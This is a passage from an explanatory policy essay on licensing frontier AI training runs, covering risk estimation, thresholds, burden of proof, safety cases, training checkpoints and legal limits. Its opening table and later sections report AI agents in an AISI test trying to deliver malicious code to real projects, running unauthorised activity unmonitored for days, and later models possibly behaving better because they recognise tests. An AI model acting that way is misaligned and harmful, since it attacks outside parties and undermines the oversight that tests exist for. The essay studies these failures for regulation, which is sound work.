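| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
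| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

An official who used GPT-5.5's score to judge an application for its successors would have expected almost no attacks, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra reached 32 per cent. An official who used Mythos 5's score to predict Mythos 5.1's would have overestimated it by a factor of 200. Models also differed widely when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

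The reasons in the last column might have helped, because scores alone would not have shown why GPT-5.5 held back. It mostly did so because it expected practical obstacles, which suggests that a more capable successor might go further.

Testing the new model itself would be better, but even the results of that are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the later models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning treated its tools' results as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, so it might behave differently on a real network.

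Tests before release can also find a problem but understate its severity. Anthropic noted, when writing about similar incidents, that it had described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models. AISI saw the severe form after Anthropic had given selected customers access to Mythos 5. Rare failures are even harder to catch. If a model misbehaves in 1 task out of 10,000, a regulator who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The same model would misbehave about 100 times a day if it performed a million tasks daily.

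### Estimating the risk

To apply "effective protection", the official has to decide how much risk to the public is acceptable, then estimate how much this run would create. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two leading methods of estimation. One represents how AI capabilities, attackers and defences affect each other as a network of linked probabilities. The other breaks a scenario into steps, and experts estimate how likely each step is.

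A biological attack shows how the step-by-step method works. Koessler and colleagues divide one into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose ten groups a year attempt such an attack, and each has the same chance, *q*, of completing each stage once it has completed the one before. The expected number of successful attacks per year is:

10 × *q*<sup>5</sup>

| Chance of completing each stage | Successful attacks per year | Average time between attacks |
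|---|---|---|
| 10% (no AI help) | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 20% | 0.0032 | About 310 years |
| 30% | 0.0243 | About 41 years |

On these illustrative figures, two experts who disagree only about whether the AI model would raise *q* to 20 or 30 per cent would reach final estimates that differ by a factor of almost eight. Before training, they would also have to guess how capable the model will be. Jackson and colleagues add that most current risk models assume their inputs vary independently, which is rarely justified. An AI model that helps with one stage may well help with the others.

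Breaking the problem down is still useful because it shows where experts disagree and which stage a safety measure should target. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different stages, which makes it harder for anyone to reach the overall estimate they want.

### Where to set the limit

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Other industries use such thresholds, but they don't agree on one that the AI regulator could copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British threshold for transporting dangerous substances that accepts a risk of 1 in a million a year. A Swiss threshold for fixed installations and tunnels rejects anything above 1 in a billion a year. A training run with a risk of 1 in 10 million a year would meet the British threshold but exceed the Swiss one a hundredfold.

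Most regulators seem to have copied their risk thresholds from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. They think AI may need its own comparison of costs and benefits because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. That comparison would be difficult because the benefits are hard to estimate. Maritime regulators have used company revenue, but an AI company's revenue might miss most of the value of a scientific discovery. A threshold based on costs and benefits would also give up the strict limit on harm that a majority of New Zealand's Supreme Court imposed on seabed mining.

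Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safety measures. In their view, developers should then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because they can test these more reliably. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

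More recent work gives little reason to change that advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 per cent for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because its framework attached no probability to any specific risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Many also count only the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. A developer that used a competitor's equally dangerous model as its baseline could report no added risk. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on how best to model AI risk.

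Licensing a training run is also difficult because nobody can test whether a model exceeds a capability threshold before the model exists. The licence can still require the developer to stop training if the model reaches that threshold.

### How the burden of proof decides the application

Suppose the regulator asks five experts to estimate the chance that this run will lead to a disaster killing more than 1,000 people. They answer 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The regulator considers all five estimates credible, so it treats a party's claim as proved only if every estimate supports it.

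| Highest acceptable risk | Developer must show the risk is lower | Objectors must show the risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Approved | Approved |
| 1 in 2,000 | Refused | Approved |
| 1 in 200,000 | Refused | Approved |
| 1 in 5 million | Refused | Refused |

For any limit between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the result of this application depends only on the burden of proof. A legislature that set a limit in that range but left the burden undefined would not have settled whether the application succeeds.

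A lower standard of proof would make the limit matter more. If a party needed the support of only three experts, the run would pass a limit of 1 in 2,000 and fail one of 1 in 200,000, whoever bore the burden of proof. The result also depends on how the estimates are combined. The middle estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 450, because the most pessimistic expert's estimate makes up most of it. The run would therefore pass a limit of 1 in 2,000 on the middle estimate but fail it on the average.

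Bracketed words in the seabed draft forbid a favourable recommendation if the Commission "is unable to determine" whether a plan complies. The same wording in a law on AI training could amount to a ban on larger models, because before almost any frontier run, an honest regulator would probably be unable to determine whether it would meet a strict limit. If objectors had to prove danger instead, the regulator would approve nearly everything, since the evidence they needed would not exist yet.

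### What a safety case can establish

A developer has a better chance of proving the narrower claim that the run is safe even if the model turns out to be dangerous. This claim corresponds to the third part of the test, which bans effects outside the approved data centre. The seabed draft's similar ban on effects outside the contract area may be too strict for any mine to meet, because sediment drifts. Engineers have more control over a computer network than over drifting sediment.

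The safety case might claim that nobody can copy the weights without several employees' approval, that the training computers cannot reach the public internet, and that staff will stop the run if the model becomes more capable than forecast. Before training starts, an inspector can check the network connections, hire people to attempt a break-in, and rehearse a shutdown. These checks don't require predicting the model's intentions or abilities, though a very capable model might find flaws that human testers missed.

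UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) draws a similar lesson, arguing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In the July incident, the agents did not have to break out of anything because AISI had given them internet access. Nobody was monitoring their behaviour live, and the unauthorised activity continued over several days until security staff noticed unusual traffic. A good safety case would have had to justify both giving the agents internet access and not monitoring them live.

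The security condition alone is hard to meet. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for AI developers. Belfield reported in 2024 that no developer met the third, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The highest levels address theft by governments, and Belfield expects developers to need help from intelligence agencies to reach them.

Jackson and colleagues warn that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or produce numerical estimates, and that their claims can be hard to verify. They recommend using risk models as evidence within a safety case. In our application, the safety case could justify starting the run under tight control, but not releasing an untested model.

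### Who would decide

The regulator would have to judge evidence that comes mostly from the applicant. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know more about their models' abilities, while governments know more about terrorists, foreign spies and weaknesses in national defences. A regulator with both kinds of information could make a better estimate than a company or government could alone, but it would need expert staff and security clearances.

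Carpenter and Ezell compare AI developers with banks, whose examiners observe hundreds or thousands of indicators every quarter. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies but would still need enough staff to run its own tests, because a developer that must pass a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates of risk.

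The legislature could have technical staff estimate the risk and commissioners who answer to elected politicians decide how much risk to accept. The seabed system blurs these roles by making it very hard for governments to reject a mine that the expert Commission has recommended.

### Fermi 1 and staged approval

Under staged approval, the regulator does not have to answer every question at the start. It approves a first step whose risks it can judge, then uses the results to decide on the next. The nuclear regulator's early experience shows both the appeal and the danger of this approach.

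In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building the Fermi 1 reactor under a rule that allowed a provisional construction permit while some technical information was missing. The commission found reasonable assurance that the company could eventually run the reactor safely at the site, and left the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. Unions sued, arguing that the law required the definitive finding before construction began.

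The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice William Brennan reasoned that the permit gave the company no right to operate the reactor, and that the company was building at its own financial risk. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, expecting that once the company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side rather than the public's.

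The commission later let the reactor operate. Its operators kept it at very low power for more than two years, then began raising the power at the end of 1965. In October 1966 loose metal plates, which designers had added as a safety feature, blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Raising the power in stages did not prevent the accident, but the reactor was running well below full power and the operators shut it down without a significant release of radiation.

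### Checkpoints during training

Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a regulator could test these before letting the run continue. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a system based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, in which a developer would need a "Training Authorization" before a large run. The authorisation would include a timeline, a forecast of how the model's capabilities should progress, and verified safety and security measures. Estimates of a checkpoint's capabilities would then show how predictable and manageable the training is.

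For our 10<sup>28</sup>-operation run, the regulator could schedule tests after 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the computation. The first checkpoint would have used as much computing power as the developer's last model. If it were already far more capable than that model, the forecast would be too low and the regulator could reconsider early. The 50 per cent checkpoint should be a much better guide to the finished model than the last model is, because it would have used half the finished model's computing power rather than a tenth.

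The tests need not be very expensive. The run costs about $33 million a day, so three one-week pauses would cost up to about $700 million if the computers sat idle. If the developer kept training while the regulator tested a saved copy, the run would advance by less than 5 per cent during each week of testing. The regulator could insist on a full pause only if a result came close to a stopping point.

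Checkpoints are weaker than the stages at Fermi 1 in one respect, because a half-trained model may already be worth stealing or able to act on other computers, whereas a half-built reactor without fuel cannot melt. The safeguards therefore have to be in place before the first stage and cover the tests too, since AISI's incident happened during a test.

An early checkpoint may also look less capable and less troublesome than the final model, because developers often add training towards the end that makes the model better at long tasks. The regulator could ask the developer to give a copy of the checkpoint some of this training before testing it. Salvador also warns that some abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably. More frequent tests would detect such a jump sooner, though they could not predict it.

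Douglas's worry about momentum applies here. Halfway through the computation, our developer would have spent about $2.5 billion, and a competitor might be about to release a similar model. An official who had to define "precautionary" at that point would be under heavy pressure to let the run continue. The licence should therefore specify in advance which test results would stop the run, what the developer could do to restart it, and who would decide.

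The regulator also has to enforce the conditions it attaches to later stages. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that US regulators approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator could avoid some of this by making each stage of approval expire automatically unless the developer supplied the results.

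### Three academic designs and their authors' doubts

Carpenter and Ezell, Salvador and Belfield all consider official approval before training, but they have different doubts about it.

Carpenter and Ezell analyse drug approval, in which a regulator requires tests and can veto a product based on the results. They think the two powers reinforce each other, because a company that needs approval will test more thoroughly. The system works for drugs partly because regulators can identify each product, observe the trials and assign probabilities to known harms such as liver damage. Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Developers can alter models easily, and testers tend to look for failures they have already imagined, as banking regulators did before 2008 when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Better testing methods and a small number of large developers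 could improve the fit, so Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an approval system for AI.

Salvador proposes the most detailed procedure. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to check each one. After training, the developer would have to pass every experiment. Salvador doubts that anyone can yet write a complete list of requirements or design reliable experiments, and worries that a developer might secretly use an uncertified model internally. Such a list would gradually turn the standard into rules, much as regulations did for "adequate protection".

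Belfield proposes introducing the approval requirement in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large runs, then submit risk assessments, possibly as safety cases, and eventually need permission. Regulators would refuse a run unless they were assured that its risks were low enough, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Belfield acknowledges that the design assumes progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. If developers found much more efficient methods, or could spread training across many small sites, regulators might miss dangerous runs.

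| Design | Before training | During training | Before release | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and Ezell | Approval possible for large runs | Regulator observes tests | Veto based on required tests | Unclear product, unfamiliar harms |
| Salvador | Training Authorization | Monitoring and agreed requirements | Certification against the requirements | Incomplete requirements, unreliable tests |
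| Belfield | Notification, then risk assessment, then approval | Independent tests, reports on data centre use | Approval based on independent tests | Dependence on computing power |

The designs complement each other. Belfield's gradual start would give a regulator time to learn, and Salvador's checkpoints would produce some of the evidence that Carpenter and Ezell find missing. All three papers were published in 2024, before agents had attacked real organisations during tests. That incident strengthens the case for control before release, but it also confirms Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about how well tests work.

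### Capture and arbitrary refusal

Critics of undefined tests worry about how officials would use their discretion. A regulator could refuse a developer that had criticised the government and approve a similar plan from a more cooperative one. It could also come to share the industry's view, since developers would supply most of its evidence and hire many of its former staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies always have new products awaiting approval, so they have a strong reason to stay in the regulator's favour. Depending on the regulator in this way could also discourage a company from challenging an unfair decision.

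Published criteria, written reasons and a risk threshold set before anyone applies would leave less room for favouritism. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds set in advance stop companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and the same should hold for officials. Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because a regulator can respect a threshold and still accept a developer's optimistic risk estimates. Independent testing is probably the best defence, though it requires money and staff that a new regulator might not have.

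### Moving or racing abroad

A developer that cannot get a licence might train its model in another country, as seabed miners have turned to more lenient regulators, or a foreign competitor might get ahead. In either case, the public would face much the same risk and have less influence over it.

Belfield's answer relies on the physical scale of frontier training. The largest runs need vast numbers of advanced chips and enough electricity for a city, so they would be difficult to carry out in secret. Many steps in the chip supply chain also have only one to three companies. Governments could therefore let companies accumulate advanced chips only if they accepted regulation, and restrict exports to countries without a comparable system.

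This works best against developers at the frontier, and only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. After about two years, another developer could match our 10<sup>28</sup>-operation model with a tenth of the computation, perhaps in a country that has no licensing law. A licence might then provide two years to prepare. That could be valuable, but less so than keeping the capability out of dangerous hands permanently. Strict national licensing would also have greater drawbacks if foreign governments declined to join, so the objection is a good reason to seek agreement with them early.

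### Free speech and other legal limits

American developers might argue that a training licence restricts free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment to the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms that developers write but not a model's weights. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence to export an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be protected speech, but its decision doesn't bind other courts, and the law is unsettled.

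Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system even if the First Amendment applies, as long as it has proper procedural safeguards. They think a law that classifies AI research as secret would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Requiring a licence to run a computation seems less like restricting speech than banning the publication of a paper does, so our law would be easier to defend than a secrecy law.

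The undefined wording could still be a problem. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about a permit for a civil rights march, the Supreme Court required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for officials who license speech. If a court decided that training a model was speech, "approve only if the plan is precautionary" would be very unlikely to survive. Mark and Scher also consider specific drafting essential. A legislature that wanted to keep the broad standard could limit the legal risk by adding definite requirements for security, testing and stopping points.

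Administrative law may be a more immediate obstacle. Mark and Scher argue that an agency would need a new statute from Congress, and that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. They also advise Congress to specify what right a developer has to proceed and when that right begins. Under staged approval, Congress would need to make clear that permission to start a run doesn't include permission to finish it.

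### Whether resilience protects better

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means helping society withstand harmful uses of AI, for instance by fixing software flaws or detecting disease outbreaks earlier. It has a clear advantage over licensing because it protects people against a model no matter who trained it or where. It also doesn't require anyone to forecast a particular model's abilities.

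The AISI incident partly supports their view. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. This ordinary caution stopped the attack after AISI's own controls had failed to prevent it. But AISI reports that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Volunteers who maintain free software may not be able to stay this vigilant against thousands of more capable agents.

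Resilience and licensing can also support each other. In the calculation for a biological attack, better screening of orders for dangerous materials would make an attacker less likely to complete the acquisition stage. Halving that chance would halve the overall risk, which might bring a training run below the limit. A regulator could approve our run sooner in a well-defended society, and a pause at a checkpoint could give hospitals and software companies time to prepare. But some defences take years to build and this developer wants to start training now, so the official would have to judge the application by the defences that exist, including those the developer offers to pay for.
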